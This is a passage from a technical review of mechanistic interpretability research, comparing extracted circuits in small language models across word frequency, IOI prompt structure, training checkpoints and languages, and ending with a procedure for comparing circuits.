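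The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, extracting 75 more circuits. They drew the subject and a distracting noun from different frequency bands and compared the three bands they could match for word length. A circuit's advantage on its own band ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only the largest advantage, in Pythia-410M, was statistically significant. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy.

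Two patterns from the copying task did not recur in the agreement task. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. The asymmetry in the copying task is therefore probably not a general effect of word frequency. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions or the source-level comparison on agreement.

### Prompt variations in indirect object identification

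Changing the structure of a prompt may alter the computation more than changing its words. On the usual account, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) tests prompts on which this procedure should fail. One variant inserts a remark that Mary was happy between the two halves of the sentence about Mary and John. Both names then occur twice, but GPT-2 still favors "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

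The table gives the average lead of the correct name over the other in the model's scores.

| Occurrences of the correct name | Whole model | Original circuit | Newly extracted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the evaluation method, which replaces the activation on every path outside the circuit with an average. In the original circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive information only from the second "John". On the new prompts, the ablation therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is also a duplicate, and the circuit correctly suppresses "John" only because that evidence is missing.

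They then extracted new circuits for these prompts. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original circuit, plus 10 or 20 edges that carry information about the repeated "Mary". This is good evidence that the model reuses its components, but the usual account no longer explains what they do, because the model must also select which repeated name to suppress. One early head seems to influence this selection by attending mainly to whichever name came first.

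Average agreement with the model can hide such problems. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 IOI prompts, and the model predicted the wrong name on 640 of them. A circuit that always predicted the right name would agree with the model on about 99% of these prompts while reproducing none of the model's errors.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) extracts a separate circuit for every prompt. For each place where a head attends strongly, the method looks for the earlier components that caused it to attend there. It splits each component's output along the singular vectors of the head's query-key product and removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals the head responded to. Two circuits can then use the same heads but differ in the signals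 passed between those heads.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of smaller clusters, depending on the prompt's wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such clusters prompt families.

GPT-2's two clusters differ mainly in one name-mover head, which copies the answer in both. The signals that guide its attention have a negative cosine similarity between the clusters. When the correct name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the name-mover head's attention depends on more general cues about sentence structure.

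This is better evidence for different computations than a difference in edges, because it concerns what a shared component responds to. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether the signals from one cluster would still work on prompts from the other. A language model also wrote and judged the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed the test for a reliable description. The frequency experiments do not contradict their finding, because comparing edges cannot reveal a change in signals within an edge.

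### How much attribution scores vary

Some variation between circuits comes from the scores that determine which edges to keep. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so how much the model relies on an edge depends on the input. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so averaging over different small datasets can easily rank different edges highest.

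Resampling the original prompts gave the average overlap of 0.56 mentioned earlier. Generating new datasets gave 0.79, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80, though the last figure is not fully comparable because the agreement prompts were not paraphrased. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is surprising because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset.

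The choice of method mattered even more in some cases. For IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two variants of the method returned circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. However, all the IOI circuits for this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts, and we can't learn how a model does a task from differences between circuits that don't reproduce its behaviour.

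Bayat Makou and colleagues had the same problem. EAP-IG circuits of the same sizes as their ACDC circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy. They therefore also tested larger EAP-IG circuits that kept at least half of the accuracy, and found own-band advantages of 0.8 to 4.6 points. EAP-IG selects quite different edges from ACDC, so this result supports their conclusion that band-specific circuits have at most a small advantage.

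### Training and model size

The main evidence on how circuits change during training comes from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, one attention head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model could still do the task.

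To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, they identified the circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a third group raises the score of the right name or lowers that of the wrong one. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating that step's heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the step. This ratio was above 70% for the third group and generally above 50% for the other two. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and it was also high in the larger models.

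This is evidence that the algorithm is stable at the level of head types, because a model that had switched to a different method would have shown lower shares. But shares of 50–70% leave room for other contributions, and Franco and colleagues' results show that heads of the same type can respond to different signals. Pythia-160M, unlike larger models, also did not use the heads that directly detect duplicate tokens, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

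Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size. All Pythia models see the same training data, which might explain the common timing. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints across all random seeds of Pythia-14M. But similar timing does not establish that these heads go on to form the same circuits.

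Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family and tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks may allow more algorithms, so models could differ more in how they solve them.

### Tasks and languages

Models also reuse components across tasks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the circuits for IOI and for naming an object's colour share about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues extracted each circuit only once and compared whole heads, so the result does not show whether the heads exchange the same information in both tasks.

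In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma 2B's circuits for subject-verb agreement were consistent across English and Spanish and used the same direction for singular and plural in both languages. They too extracted one circuit per language.

Franco and colleagues compared signals as well as components, using IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The languages therefore share components and some signals, while other signals are specific to a language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits. The correlation between syntactic distance and circuit distance was 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2 2B, but they consider this result only suggestive because four languages give just six pairs.

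These recent studies improved the methods more than they extended them to new models. Bayat Makou and colleagues still use Pythia, while Franco and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues use no models larger than Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. None of them shows how circuits vary in the much larger models now in use.

### A procedure for comparing circuits

The evidence supports the following procedure for deciding whether two conditions involve different computations. The conditions can be kinds of prompt, checkpoints or languages.

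1. Extract several circuits for each condition, using fresh data each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten hours each.
2. Keep the edges that recur in most extractions, then test the combined circuit again. If three routes can do the same step and each extraction finds a different one, a majority vote discards all three and the combined circuit fails.
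3. Test every circuit on every condition at edge level, and compare its accuracy with the whole model's. A circuit that does better than the model is a warning sign, as the IOI prompts with two repeated names showed. If accuracy falls only on the other condition, the computations probably differ. If it does not fall, the shared components may still receive different signals, which requires a finer test.
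4. Include a case in which the mechanisms are known to differ, and report the smallest difference the test could have detected. Two entirely separate mechanisms make an easy control. A pair that shares most of its components would be a better one, because the differences between prompts, checkpoints and languages are likely to be of that kind.
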